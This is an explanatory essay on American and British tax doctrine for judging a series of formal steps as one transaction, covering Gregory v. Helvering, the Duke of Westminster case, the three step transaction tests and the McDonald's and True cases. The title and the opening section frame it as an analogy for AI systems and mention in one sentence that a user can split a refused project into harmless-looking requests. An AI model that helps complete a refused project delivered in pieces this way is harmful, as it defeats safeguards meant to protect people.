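# Step transaction doctrine and purpose tests: how tax law judges a series of formal steps, and what that offers for judging requests to AI

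## How a chain of formal steps can lower a tax bill

Tax avoidance means lowering a tax bill through arrangements that the taxpayer discloses, or could disclose, and that purportedly meet the letter of the law. A common method is to split one deal into several steps, each with its own legal form, such as forming a company, issuing shares or selling an asset. The tax on the chain can be far lower than the tax on the direct deal, though the property ends up in the same hands. Courts and legislatures have responded with tests that apply to the whole series. Under the American step transaction doctrine, a court may tax formally separate steps as one transaction. The results of other tests depend on what the steps changed or what they were for. An AI system that handles requests one at a time faces a similar problem, because a person can split a project that the system would refuse into requests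 that each look harmless.

Suppose an owner holds all the shares of a company, and the company holds an asset worth 100 that the owner wants to take out. If the company hands it over directly, the whole 100 counts as a dividend. If dividends are taxed at 40%, the owner owes 40.

Now suppose the company first moves the asset into a new company, whose shares go to the owner. The owner then winds up the new company and, as its only shareholder, receives the asset. A payout on winding up, called a liquidation, counts as a sale of the shares, so the owner may subtract what those shares cost. Suppose that cost is 40, which is part of what the owner originally paid for the old company. That leaves a gain of 60, which is taxed at 20%, so the tax is 12. The owner ends up with the same asset but pays 28 less in tax.

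Subtracting the cost removes 40 from the taxable amount, which saves 16 at the dividend rate, and taxing the remaining 60 at the lower rate saves another 12, for a total of 28. The new company is needed to separate this one asset from everything else the old company owns, so that the owner can liquidate a company that contains only the asset he or she wants.

### Gregory v. Helvering

The example simplifies a real plan. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which owned 1,000 shares of the Monitor Securities Corporation. The Monitor shares could be sold at a large profit, but the obvious ways for her to get that profit were expensive. If United sold the shares, it would owe tax on its gain, and Gregory would owe surtax, an additional tax on personal income, when she received the money as a dividend. If United gave her the shares instead, they would also count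 as a dividend. Liquidating United would have brought more favorable tax treatment, but, as Layser explains in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup* (2023), it would also have given her property she did not want to take out of the company.

Her solution took six days. On September 18, 1928, she had the Averill Corporation formed in Delaware. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its shares to Gregory. On September 24, she dissolved Averill, received its only assets, the Monitor shares, and immediately sold them for $133,333.33. Averill never did any other business, and nobody intended it to.

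She reported a gain of $76,007.88, the sale price less a cost of $57,325.45. Polito (2014) traces that cost in *Helvering v. Gregory*, a critical study of the case. Gregory had paid $350,000 for her United shares. She assigned part of that $350,000 to Averill, in proportion to the value that had moved there, and left $292,674.55 with United. United had bought the Monitor shares in 1922 for $10,413.07. About two thirds of the gain qualified for the lower capital gains rate because she had held 3,300 of her 5,000 United shares for more than two years.

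Under the Revenue Act of 1928, a shareholder owed no tax on receiving shares that a company distributed under a "plan of reorganization". The Act's definition of a reorganisation included any transfer of all or part of a corporation's assets to another corporation, if the first corporation or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United's transfer to Averill met this definition because United had transferred part of its assets and Gregory, its stockholder, controlled Averill.

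The Commissioner of Internal Revenue nonetheless disregarded the steps and taxed Gregory as if United had paid her the Monitor shares as a dividend, at their full value. The Board of Tax Appeals heard the dispute first and sided with Gregory in 1932. It reasoned that Averill was a real corporation and the transfers had really happened, so their purpose was irrelevant. It also reasoned that Congress had drafted the Act in such detail that it left little room for inference.

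On March 19, 1934, Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit reversed the Board in *Helvering v. Gregory*. He accepted that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, and that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". But he reasoned that facts can fit the dictionary definition of every term in a statute and still fall outside what Congress meant, because a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". He concluded from the committee reports that Congress had exempted reorganisations so that tax would not obstruct ordinary business transactions, and this transfer had no business purpose. Hand rejected the Commissioner's view that Averill had never existed, and he accepted that it had exchanged its shares for assets. But the exchange was not a reorganisation, so what Gregory received was a dividend.

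The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed in *Gregory v. Helvering*, decided on January 7, 1935. Justice George Sutherland's opinion defended tax planning but rejected this plan. A taxpayer's right to reduce tax, he wrote, "by means which the law permits, cannot be doubted". That right covers only permitted means, so the court had to decide what the statute permitted before considering anyone's motive. The question was whether Gregory had done "the thing which the statute intended". Sutherland read the Act as describing a transfer made under a plan to reorganise corporate business. Even if Gregory's wish to save tax is ignored, her plan used a company that existed for six days in order to pass a parcel of shares to its owner. Sutherland called it "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization". If the reorganisation had been real, her wish to save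 tax would not have counted against her.

Sutherland separates motive from function a little less cleanly than he made it sound. He sets the tax motive aside, then faults the plan for having "no business or corporate purpose". Purpose here means the function the steps served rather than what Gregory wanted, and a judge can infer that function from what Averill did and did not do. When one person owns every company involved, function and motive are hard to distinguish.

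Whether the Court looked at the right step is still disputed. David Elkins, whose article Layser reviews, argues that the reorganisation gave Gregory no tax advantage. It only divided her company in two, and the saving came from the liquidation rules and the capital gains rate, which nobody at the time thought it abusive to use. In the invented example, too, the whole 28 appears at the liquidation. But the saving depends on the earlier step being free of tax. Without the exemption, Gregory would have owed dividend tax on receiving the Averill shares, leaving nothing to save. Layser is also unsure how much any single provision should matter when the transaction as a whole was arguably abusive.

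Elkins's argument about the remedy is stronger. In 2003 Congress extended capital gains rates to qualified dividends, which removed much of the reason for plans like Gregory's. If both rates in the example were 20%, the tax on the dividend would be 20, and the saving would shrink from 28 to the 8 that comes from subtracting the cost.

### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

On May 7, 1935, four months after *Gregory*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached the opposite result in *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster*. The case is usually dated 1936, the year of its law report. The Duke could not deduct his servants' wages when working out his surtax, but he could deduct annual payments that a deed bound him to make. From 1930 he therefore signed deeds promising weekly sums to people in his employment, from gardeners and laundrymen to an architect, for seven years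 or for the joint lives of the Duke and the employee.

The judges treated the gardener Frank Allman as typical. His deed gave him 38 shillings a week whether or not he did any more work. A letter from the Duke's solicitors said he was free to claim full wages on top, but that they expected him to accept just enough to bring the total up to his old pay. Allman signed an acknowledgment. Lord Atkin assumed, for the sake of argument, that the old wage was 60 shillings. In that case, Allman kept doing the same job for the same 60 shillings, but 38 of them now came under the deed, and the Duke could deduct those 38.

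The tax commissioners held that the 38 shillings were "in substance" wages. The Lords disagreed by four votes to one. Lord Tomlin wanted the supposed doctrine of substance abandoned because it would replace "the golden and streight metwand [measuring rod] of the law" with "the incertain and crooked cord of discretion". Tomlin took the substance of an arrangement to be the legal rights and duties it created, and Allman's right to his 38 shillings did not depend on his working.

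Lord Atkin dissented, but he accepted that a court must not go beyond the legal effect of the documents, so he was not defending the commissioners' approach. He differed from the other four judges over the letter, and so over what Allman, the gardener, could have sued for. Atkin read the letter as a binding contract under which Allman would keep his old wage and take the deed money as part payment of it.

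Another important difference from Gregory's case is that the Duke took on a new risk. Lord Macmillan noted that the Duke's servants could leave, work for somebody else and still collect their weekly sums, a risk few employers would want to take. The deeds exposed the Duke to it for up to seven years. Averill was gone within a week and exposed Gregory to no risk that she didn't already bear as the owner of United.

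Politics may explain some of the contrast. Hand decided *Gregory* during a scandal over tax avoidance by leading industrialists and bankers, including the former Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon. Likhovski (2004), in *The Duke and the Lady*, counts the scandal as a major influence on the outcome. In Britain, public interest in tax avoidance had faded by the mid-1930s. Likhovski (2006), in *Tax Law and Public Opinion*, gives this as one reason for the Duke's victory, along with the British courts' old reluctance to intervene in tax. The British courts later began to apply tax statutes to a series of steps as a whole.

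### Avoidance, substance and the choice between rules and standards

Gregory and the Duke were both avoiders, whereas evasion involves hiding or misstating facts. Neither man concealed what had happened, and each argued about its legal effect. The Duke would have come close to evasion if nobody had meant to honour his deeds and they had been used, in Tomlin's words, "as a cloak to conceal a different transaction", but the Crown never suggested that. An avoider who loses in court owes the tax that the plan failed to remove. According to *Tax Avoidance*, a British text, the British tax authority has called some schemes ineffective without calling them illegal. Hand used "avoid" and "evade" almost interchangeably, so older opinions need to be read with care.

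Both courts also said they were looking at substance. The form of a step is its legal shape and label, and under the principle of substance over form, tax follows what was done in reality. The Lords took "reality" to mean enforceable rights, while Hand and Sutherland took it to mean what the steps accomplished, so they could disregard even a valid corporation with validly issued shares for tax purposes.

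Tomlin's measuring rod and cord illustrate a wider choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes the result in advance through conditions that anyone can check, such as who controls the new company immediately after the transfer. Under a standard, a judge decides afterwards whether the facts show a quality such as a genuine business purpose. Planners can design a transaction to meet a rule's exact conditions. If Congress had denied the exemption only to companies that lasted less than a month, the next planner would have kept a company like Averill going for two. A standard gives planners no such threshold to work around, but it leaves people with honest plans less sure how they will be taxed.

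Polito's case against Hand centres on predictability. Hand relied on committee reports but passed over the part that praised the reorganisation rules for letting taxpayers work out their tax before they acted. Polito adds that Congress had never settled on one principle for taxing companies and their owners. On this view, the Act was a bargain between rival views and its wording was the best evidence of that bargain, but Hand replaced it with a preference for taxing profits twice, once in the company and once in the shareholder's hands. This is a serious objection to Hand's confidence about what Congress meant, but a weaker one to the narrower point that a reorganisation should actually reorganise a company.

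The argument has revived with textualism, the view that judges should follow a statute's enacted words. Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, reports that textualist judges have increasingly rejected or limited the doctrines derived from *Gregory*, out of concern for taxpayers who rely on the text. Silver (2026), in *Tax-tualism*, argues that the threat to these doctrines has grown since *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court decision that requires courts to find the best reading of a statute and limits agencies' discretion. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Gregory, Textualism, and Tax Shelters*, by contrast, wants courts to weigh the long-term risks of letting tax shelters succeed. American law on corporate reorganisations now uses both detailed statutory conditions, which Congress added later and which Gregory's plan would have failed, and a business purpose requirement, which is in a Treasury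 regulation.

A court can ask whether a series of steps is really one transaction, whether it changed anything real, and what it was for. All three counted against Gregory. She did not dispute that every step belonged to a single plan to reduce taxes, going through Averill left her in the same position as a dividend would have, and no business benefited. The Duke's case was mixed. His deeds were plainly a device to save surtax, as even the judges who found for him could see, but they created debts that his servants could enforce. The owner in the invented example is in Gregory's position, at least if the new company lasts only a few days. If the company holds the asset for five years and runs a business with it before the owner winds it up, it becomes hard to decide even whether the steps are one transaction, and American courts have three different tests for that.

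## Three American tests for treating several steps as one

Under the step transaction doctrine, American courts use three tests to decide whether to treat several steps as one. The binding commitment test, the narrowest, requires a legal obligation to take the later steps. The mutual interdependence test requires that the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones. The end result test, the broadest, requires that the parties intended the final result from the outset. Joining steps can lower a tax bill as well as raise it, so taxpayers sometimes ask for it.

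### Binding commitment

The binding commitment test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). In 1961 the Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Company moved its business in Oregon, Washington and Idaho into a new company, Pacific Northwest Bell. It then gave its shareholders rights to buy shares in the new company for $16 each. The Gordons, who owned a small stake in Pacific, bought 256 shares for $4,096 on a day when the market price averaged $26, so they gained about $2,560.

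That gain counted as a dividend unless it qualified for an exemption for companies that divide in two. The exemption required Pacific to distribute at least 80% of the new company, but the 1961 offer covered only about 57%. Pacific offered the rest in 1963. The Gordons argued that the two offers were a single distribution of the whole company.

The Court refused to join them. In 1961 Pacific had told shareholders that it expected to offer the rest within about three years, depending on its need for capital, but it had not promised any particular amount, date or price. Justice Harlan reasoned that income tax is calculated year by year, so the tax on a 1961 transaction could not remain undecided indefinitely because of later events that might never happen. The later steps could fall in a later tax year, but for a transaction to count as a "first step", he wrote, "there must be a binding commitment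 to take the later steps".

Under the binding commitment test, a court asks whether the contracts and other obligations in place when the parties took the first step required them to take the later ones. The court can usually decide this from the documents, and it does not consider private intentions. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), Judge Simpson saw certainty as the test's advantage because it helps shareholders plan. He also noted the usual objection that taxpayers can easily manipulate the result.

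Taxpayers can avoid the binding commitment test by not signing anything. Parties who trust each other may not need a contract, and a sole owner does not need anyone's promise. In *King Enterprises Inc. v. United States* (1969), decided the year after *Gordon*, the U.S. Court of Claims confined the requirement to the kind of corporate division at issue in *Gordon*. The court warned that if the requirement applied everywhere, the step transaction doctrine would be "a dead letter", because taxpayers could exempt themselves merely by avoiding commitments. According to The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021), an overview for practitioners, courts now seldom use the test and apply it only where a substantial period separates the steps.

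### Mutual interdependence

Under the interdependence test, a court asks whether the legal relations that one step created "would have been fruitless without a completion of the series". The evidence includes what the parties agreed and when, which steps they could still cancel, and what each step achieved on its own.

An early example, the U.S. Tax Court's *American Bantam Car Co. v. Commissioner* (1948), concerned another exemption, for people who put property into a company in return for shares and control at least 80% of the company immediately afterwards. *Attacking Tax Shelters* (Grossberg, 2018) illustrates how much joining the steps can matter in such a case. George puts property that cost him $10 and is now worth $100 into a new company in return for 100 shares. Ten days later he sells 40 of the shares for $40. If the steps are separate, the contribution is exempt and George has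 a taxable gain of $36 on the sale. If they are one transaction, he ends up with less than 80% of the company, so the exemption fails and his taxable gain is $90.

In *American Bantam*, three associates had bought business assets for $5,000 in cash, subject to debts of $219,099.83. On June 3, 1936, they put these assets into a new company in return for 300,000 common shares, the only shares it had issued. Underwriters were to sell preferred shares to the public, and could earn some of the associates' common shares by doing so. In October 1937 one underwriter earned 87,900 of those shares, which took the associates below the 80% needed for control. The company did not want to use the associates' cost to compute its depreciation, so it argued that everything up to October 1937 was one transaction and that the associates had therefore never had control.

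The Tax Court kept the steps separate because it found that the associates would have formed the company and exchanged the assets even if the plan for selling preferred shares had failed. They had only an oral understanding with the underwriters until June 8, five days after the exchange. Even then, the underwriters had to earn their shares, and the associates could cancel the arrangement. Joining the steps would also have meant waiting 15 months to find out who had control "immediately after the exchange". The court distinguished two earlier cases in which the owners, before forming the company, had signed contracts obliging them to pass on some of their shares. A contract is therefore strong evidence of interdependence, though the test does not formally require one.

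In the Seventh Circuit case *Redding v. Commissioner* (1980), shareholders of the Indianapolis Water Company also asked the court to treat separate steps as one. The company wanted to separate from Shorewood, a subsidiary that owned land around its reservoirs, and to raise money to develop that land. In January 1971, it gave its shareholders warrants. Two warrants and $5 bought one Shorewood share. The warrants lasted about two weeks and traded for $0.39 to $1.05 each. The tax exemption for corporate divisions covered a distribution of shares but not of warrants, so the shareholders wanted the warrants and the shares to count as one distribution of shares.

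The Tax Court agreed with them, but the Seventh Circuit applied all three tests and reversed. On interdependence, it found that the Water Company would have sold the Shorewood shares and raised its money even if none of its own shareholders had used their warrants, because other investors could buy the warrants and underwriters had promised to take any shares left over. The end result test did not help the shareholders either. If the aim had been to make them owners of Shorewood, the company could have given them the shares directly. It used transferable warrants because it also wanted new investors' money.

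No one had a binding commitment to use the warrants either, but the court treated this as only one factor. The steps in *Gordon* fell in different tax years, whereas these steps were a few weeks apart, so there was little danger of leaving the tax unsettled.

The Tax Adviser describes *Kuper*, a 1976 case in which the Fifth Circuit joined the steps because they were interdependent. The same people owned a property company and a car dealership. They transferred their property company shares to the dealership, which put cash into the property company the same day. The next day, the dealership gave the property company's shares to one owner in exchange for that owner's one-third stake in the dealership. The court thought it unlikely that anyone would have taken one of these steps without expecting the others, and taxed the series as an exchange of shares between the owners.

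To escape the interdependence test, a planner has to give each step what an earlier case, quoted in The Tax Adviser, called a "reasoned economic justification standing alone". This is harder than leaving a contract unsigned, because a company formed for one transfer may have to do actual business. But the justification can be modest. The warrants in *Redding* existed for only about two weeks, and it helped that they had a market price.

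### End result

Under the end result test, a court joins steps that were "component parts of a single transaction intended from the outset" to reach the final result. The test applies even if no one was obliged to complete the later steps. It depends on what the parties intended when they took the first step, which a court has to infer from testimony, negotiations, advice and later conduct.

King Enterprises, then a coffee company, was one of 11 shareholders in Tenco, which made instant coffee. In September 1959 the shareholders agreed to sell Tenco to Minute Maid, a producer of frozen juice, for $3 million in cash, $2.55 million in promissory notes and Minute Maid shares worth about $5.8 million. In December, Minute Maid's directors approved a merger of Tenco into Minute Maid, which took effect the following spring.

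If the sale stood alone, King owed tax on its whole gain. If the sale and the merger were one reorganisation, King owed nothing yet on the $541,717 of Minute Maid shares it received. The other $520,894, in cash and notes, could count as a dividend, and a company could deduct 85% of dividends from another company. King filed its return on that basis, which left only about $78,000 of the cash and notes taxable.

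The government replied that Minute Maid had no obligation to merge with Tenco and had not intended to at the time of the sale. The record contained no express statement before the agreement that Minute Maid intended to merge. But its officers had already considered merging its other subsidiaries into the parent, and its general counsel had discussed the idea with its president. A merger with Tenco would save about $50,000 in duplicate costs. It would also raise by an estimated $750,000 the cost at which Minute Maid could value Tenco's foreign shares for tax.

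The U.S. Court of Claims did not believe that experienced businesspeople had overlooked all this. It suspected that "the record of intentions is edited", and gave more weight to "the logic of tell-tale facts" than to what the witnesses said. It treated the steps as one transaction, and King won. The inference was reasonable, but the fact that the merger made financial sense in December does not prove that anyone had already decided on it in September.

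Planners can avoid the end result test by leaving the outcome undecided, or by leaving no evidence that they had decided it. The Tax Adviser reports that a court will want proof of an agreement or understanding between the parties. In *Weikel* (1986), a taxpayer formed a company and later exchanged its shares for those of a public company. The Tax Court kept the steps separate because the negotiations were unfinished when the taxpayer formed the company. The Tax Adviser adds that courts cannot apply the test literally, since it would then cover every business deal done in stages for ordinary commercial reasons.

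### Two sales of restaurants to McDonald's

Two cases about people who sold McDonald's restaurants back to McDonald's show most clearly why intent matters. In both, the company paid with its own shares because accounting rules barred its preferred method, "pooling of interests", for cash purchases. The shares were unregistered, so the sellers could not freely sell them to the public, but they negotiated a right to have the shares registered. The sellers had no obligation to sell, and they sold nearly all of their shares within eight months.

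The legal issue was also the same. A merger qualified as a reorganisation only if the sellers kept a real stake in the combined business, a requirement called continuity of interest. If the merger and the later share sale were one transaction, the sellers had in effect taken cash and kept no stake, so they would owe tax at once. But McDonald's would benefit, because it could base its depreciation on what it had paid for the restaurants instead of on the sellers' old costs.

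The Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C.I.R.* (1982) involved Melvin Garb, Harold Stern and Lewis Imerman, who were negotiating a merger with McDonald's. They wanted cash, which was the main obstacle to a deal, so McDonald's offered to include the shares they would receive in a public offering planned for June 1973. The merger closed on April 1, and the group received 361,235 shares. In June, a negative report pushed the share price from $60 to $52 in two weeks. The group did not try to withdraw its shares from the offering, but McDonald's postponed it. When the offering went ahead in October, the group sold nearly all its shares at more than $71 each.

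McDonald's subsidiaries asked for the steps to be treated as one because they wanted the larger depreciation deductions. The Commissioner argued that the steps were separate, and the Tax Court agreed. The court accepted that the group had firmly intended to sell, but thought this did not matter without a contractual obligation.

The Seventh Circuit reversed. It concluded that the merger would not have taken place without the guarantees that the group could sell its shares. It also thought the facts satisfied the binding commitment test in spirit, "if not the letter". It relied on *Heintz*, a 1955 case in which the sellers of an arms manufacturer had accepted preferred shares only after the buyers promised to have them sold within 30 days. The Tax Court joined the steps in that case even though the buyers never put the promise into the 35-page agreement.

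In *Penrod*, McDonald's made the first approach, in February 1975, when its president told Jack Penrod that he wanted to buy the South Florida restaurants that Penrod and his relatives ran. Penrod never asked for cash. The family received 106,464 McDonald's shares on May 15, 1975, and sold about 90% of them the following January for about $60 each. This time the Commissioner argued for treating the steps as one, which would have made the family's gain taxable immediately. In both cases he took the side that would have raised more tax from the taxpayers before the court.

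Penrod was planning a rival chain called Wuv's. He had ordered a trademark search for it in 1974, and he incorporated it the day after the merger. The Commissioner inferred from this evidence that Penrod had always meant to sell his McDonald's shares to pay for Wuv's.

Judge Simpson found that Penrod had expected to keep the shares and build Wuv's at the same time. Penrod's lawyer asked for registration rights for every client in such a deal, and the family did not use theirs when they first could, in August 1975. In October, Penrod arranged a $2 million credit line for himself and Wuv's, and his representative told the bank that Penrod would keep about $2 million of McDonald's shares as collateral. His relatives had hoped to run McDonald's franchises, but they fell out with the company after the merger. The U.S. Tax Court therefore refused to join the steps under either the interdependence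 test or the end result test. It did not decide whether the lack of a binding commitment would have been enough by itself.

The letter to the bank is the best of this evidence, because it committed Penrod to keeping roughly half his shares, at that autumn's prices, and a lender was relying on it. The family's failure to sell in August is weaker evidence, because the share price was then only about $44 and they may have been waiting for it to rise. The judge admitted that he did not know their reason. The cases differ most clearly in the negotiations. Unlike Penrod, Garb and Stern's group insisted on being able to turn its shares into cash, and McDonald's designed the deal around that demand.

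Later Treasury regulations effectively overruled the Seventh Circuit's and the Tax Court's holdings on continuity of interest, so neither case is a reliable guide to how mergers are taxed today. Both still illustrate how judges use evidence of intent under the three tests.

### The 100-unit example and the role of time

The tests can give different answers for the owner who takes an asset worth 100 out of a company through a new company. The tax is 12 if the steps are taxed separately, and 40 if a court treats them as one and taxes a direct dividend. In one version, a signed plan obliges the owner to liquidate the new company within a week. In another, the owner and an adviser have the same plan but put nothing in writing. In a third, the owner signs nothing and liquidates the new company after two years, when the asset is still worth 100.

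| | Binding commitment | Mutual interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed plan** | Joined, because the owner had to liquidate: 40 | Joined, because the new company had no other use: 40 | Joined, because the plan proves the intention: 40 |
| **Unwritten understanding** | Separate, because the owner had no obligation: 12 | Joined, because the new company still had no other use: 40 | Joined if the circumstances prove the plan: 40 |
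| **Two-year gap** | Separate, because the owner had no obligation: 12 | Separate if the new company ran a business: 12. Probably joined if it only held the asset: 40 | Separate if the owner decided to liquidate later: 12. Joined if that was the plan from the start: 40 |

The signed plan is less certain than it appears in the table. If the only parties to it are the owner and the owner's companies, the owner can cancel it at will. A contract with an outsider, such as someone who has agreed to buy the asset after the liquidation, would be much firmer. The same problem arises under the end result test. The Tax Adviser reports that where a sole shareholder could easily change their mind, the Tax Court has demanded compelling evidence of a "firm and fixed plan". For the unwritten understanding, the government would have to rely on facts such as the quick liquidation and the new company's lack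 of any business.

The time between steps is evidence, but it isn't decisive. Grossberg notes that courts have joined steps as much as five years apart and kept separate others only 30 minutes apart. A short gap suggests a plan, while a long one leaves more time for something unexpected to change the parties' minds, as the Penrods said happened to them. A long gap can also affect which test a court uses, since *Gordon* required a binding commitment so that the tax on a transaction would not stay unsettled for years.

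Planners can create a gap between steps by waiting, but waiting is harder for some than for others. Garb and Stern's group wanted cash, and each month of delay exposed it to changes in the price of McDonald's shares. The owner in the example would bear the risk of the asset losing value whichever company held it, so a two-year delay may add little risk while improving the odds that the steps are treated as separate.

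### Overlapping tests and a proposed replacement

Judges have acknowledged that the tests are unclear. In *Redding*, the Seventh Circuit called them "notably abstruse", even for tax law. The court in *Penrod* acknowledged that courts have no universally accepted test for when and how to apply the doctrine. It treated interdependence as a variation of the end result test, because a judge may need to know what the parties wanted before deciding whether a step was pointless without the others. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois*, the Seventh Circuit criticised the Tax Court for applying a version of the interdependence test that was indistinguishable from the binding commitment test.

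Grossberg thinks the tests have serious conceptual problems and that scholars have given the doctrine too little attention. Even his standard illustration of the binding commitment test, a 2001 Internal Revenue Service ruling, shows that the tests overlap. In that ruling, a buyer and a target company agreed in advance on two mergers, one immediately after the other. The first merger would not have happened without the second, so the same facts also meet the interdependence test.

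Grossberg proposes replacing the three tests with two objective ones. For unrelated parties, a court would borrow from the contract law of offer and acceptance and ask whether a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood the parties' documents and conduct to show a shared intention to combine the steps. For related parties, it would apply an "economic reality" test, under which each step needs its own economic justification. The court would ask whether unrelated parties with similar business constraints would have arranged the deal in similar steps. It would ignore what the related parties actually intended, because they can disguise it too easily. Grossberg would also let taxpayers invoke the doctrine in transactions between unrelated parties.

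The two McDonald's cases would probably be decided as they were under the contract-based test. McDonald's knew that Garb and Stern's group would accept shares only if it could sell them, whereas nothing in the negotiations with Penrod gave it reason to think he planned to sell. The economic reality test would change more. The owner in the 100-unit example could no longer gain anything by keeping the plan unwritten, and waiting two years would not help much if the new company did nothing in the meantime. But it is hard to say how unrelated parties would have arranged that deal, since only an owner can take an asset out of a company as a dividend or by liquidating it.

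Courts had already given reasons for keeping several tests. In *King Enterprises*, the Court of Claims suggested that the doctrine may consist of several rules, depending on which tax provision is at issue, and that its tests share the purpose of taxing transactions according to their substance. *Redding* similarly describes the doctrine as only a way of expressing the principle of substance over form. On this view, it makes sense for a court to apply several tests and see whether they agree, as the judges did in *Redding*.

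This explains *Gordon* well, where the statute required Pacific to distribute a fixed percentage and shareholders needed to know in 1961 whether it had. It does not explain *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois*, where two courts applied what they both called the interdependence test to the same merger, under the same provision, and reached opposite conclusions about $566,403 in tax.

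## What the joined steps may be turned into, and when separate steps stand

A court that joins several steps must then decide what to tax in their place. It recharacterises the series, taxing the parties as if they had made a different and usually more direct transaction. Judges normally drop a step, such as the transfer through Averill in *Gregory*, or cancel acts that a later step undid. They have been much less willing to add events that never happened, even when the taxpayer planned the whole series in advance.

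### Dropping steps that lead nowhere

The Tenth Circuit's *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc. v. United States* (1991) is a clear example of cancelling. A grocery wholesaler's subsidiary, Super Market Developers, owned 99.97% of Weston, a holding company for supermarkets. Super Market Developers had paid $11,727,716 for its shares in Weston, whose assets were worth only $9,374,458, and wanted to deduct the $2,353,258 loss. Simply liquidating Weston would not have allowed the deduction, because a parent that owns at least 80% of a subsidiary cannot deduct a loss on liquidating it.

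Thomas Elder, who managed one of the stores, wanted to buy it. On December 23, 1980, Weston merged into a company Elder had formed, which paid $300,000 in cash and a promissory note for $9,049,703. Immediately afterwards, Super Market Developers bought back everything except Elder's store for the amount of the note plus the cash paid to Weston's few minority shareholders. It reported a taxable sale of all of Weston's assets and claimed the loss.

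The court found the steps interdependent, relying mostly on the contracts. The merger agreement would end automatically if the buy-back agreement did. The buy-back agreement covered more than $9 million of assets but referred to the merger agreement instead of listing them. To work out what to tax, the court ignored whatever the taxpayer had itself undone. The other stores and the value of the note had gone out and come back. That left the sale of one store for $300,000 and the liquidation of Weston, so the taxpayer could not deduct the loss.

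Super Market Developers argued that the merger had a business purpose, buying out the minority shareholders. The court was sceptical because those shareholders held only 97 of 329,963 shares, and it ruled that even a valid business purpose would not have prevented it from joining the steps.

The court distinguished *Granite Trust*, a 1956 case in which a parent company sold a few of its subsidiary's shares to deduct a loss on liquidation. The First Circuit allowed the deduction because the buyers really owned the shares. If one buyer had gone bankrupt the next day, the shares it bought would have been among its assets. Elder's company, by contrast, had agreed to return the other stores before it received them.

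The Tenth Circuit's *True v. United States* (1999) involved a longer series of steps. The True family owned several oil and ranching businesses, and during the 1980s it bought five ranches. Its ranching partnership, True Ranches, bought the operating assets directly, but Smokey Oil, another family company, bought the land. Smokey Oil traded the land to True Oil, a third family business, in exchange for producing oil and gas leases. True Oil then distributed the land to the family members, who contributed it to True Ranches.

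The swap was valuable because, in a tax-free exchange, the owner's cost in the old property carries over to the new. An owner cannot deduct the cost of land year by year, but can deduct the cost of an oil lease as the oil runs out. True Oil had already deducted the full cost of its leases, while Smokey Oil had just paid for the land. After the swap, Smokey Oil could deduct the price of the land as if it had paid that price for the leases. For tax purposes, True Ranches' cost in the land was zero, which would increase its tax only if it sold the land.

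The court treated True Ranches as having bought the land directly. The family admitted that it had always intended the land to go to True Ranches. Smokey Oil had no apparent reason of its own to buy ranchland, and True Oil had no apparent reason of its own to give up productive leases for it.

The Trues had a second reason for the route. The parents had more cash than their sons, and they owned 96.5% of Smokey Oil but only 73.9% of True Ranches, so buying through Smokey Oil let them pay more of the price. The court accepted this but called it a financing consideration, not a separate goal. That is a fair reason to join the steps, but a weaker one for adopting the rewritten version of the deal, in which the parents get nothing for the extra money they put in.

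The Tenth Circuit sent the dispute over a second set of steps back to the trial court, which had joined them without a trial. Two family companies without employees bought oil and gas leases and soon assigned them to True Oil or Smokey Oil in return for royalties with a guaranteed annual minimum. The oil companies could deduct those payments immediately, but they could not have immediately deducted the price of a lease. Henry True had testified that the two companies worked like any other lease broker, and that when they bought a lease, the family did not yet know who would end up with it. Brokers normally buy leases and pass them on, so each step could make sense without the other.

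### Events that never happened

Philip Grove controlled a construction company that paid no dividends. Almost every year from 1954, he gave some of its shares to his old university, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and kept a lifetime right to the income from the gift. A year or two later, the university would offer the shares to the company, which would buy them. The university invested the money on the advice of Grove's personal investment adviser and paid Grove the income each quarter.

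In *Grove v. Commissioner* (1973), Grove had given a university shares in a company, which then bought them from the university. The Commissioner argued that, in substance, the company had bought the shares from Grove, who had then given the university cash. On that view, the company's payments of $29,000 in 1963 and $25,800 in 1964 were dividends to Grove. The Second Circuit majority refused to replace a real gift and a real purchase with "two completely fictional transactions". The Commissioner had conceded that the gifts were complete, and the company had the right, but no duty, to buy the shares. Quoting an earlier case, the court said that the step transaction doctrine "cannot generate events which never took place".

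Judge Oakes dissented because he thought the purchases were inevitable. Grove controlled the company, a prudent university treasurer would not want to keep shares in a risky construction business, and the university had offered its shares for sale every time. Oakes thought Grove had in effect acquired a "low risk pension fund" without paying tax on a dividend.

Oakes has the better argument on whether the steps belonged together. He is less convincing on what to tax instead, because a dividend followed by a gift of cash has as many steps as Grove actually took. Taxing only the part of the payments that corresponded to Grove's right to income for life would have been a narrower remedy, but the Commissioner never asked for it.

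The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later adopted a clearer rule for gifts like Grove's in a 1978 ruling. It taxes the donor on the sale only if the charity, when it received the shares, was legally bound to sell them or could be compelled to. The Tax Court applied this ruling in *Rauenhorst v. Commissioner*. In *Ferguson v. Commissioner*, the court held that the donors owed tax on the gain because they gave their shares away too late. Holders of 52% of the company's shares had accepted a buyer's offer by August 31, 1988, and the donors did not make their gift until September 12.

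*Esmark, Inc. v. Commissioner*, a 1988 Tax Court case, involved far more money. Esmark owned food, energy and other businesses. In 1980 it was short of cash, and its managers thought its share price was far below the value of its parts. They decided to dispose of the energy business, held through a subsidiary called Vickers, and to buy back about half of Esmark's shares. If Esmark had sold Vickers for cash, it would have owed tax on a gain of about $453 million. But a rule that Congress later abolished let it exchange Vickers for its own shares without owing tax.

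The oil company Mobil agreed to help and offered the public $60 a share for 11,918,333 Esmark shares, about 54% of the total. It completed the purchase on October 3, 1980, and later that day exchanged those shares for 97.5% of Vickers. The IRS wanted to tax this as if Esmark had sold Vickers to Mobil for cash and then bought back its own shares.

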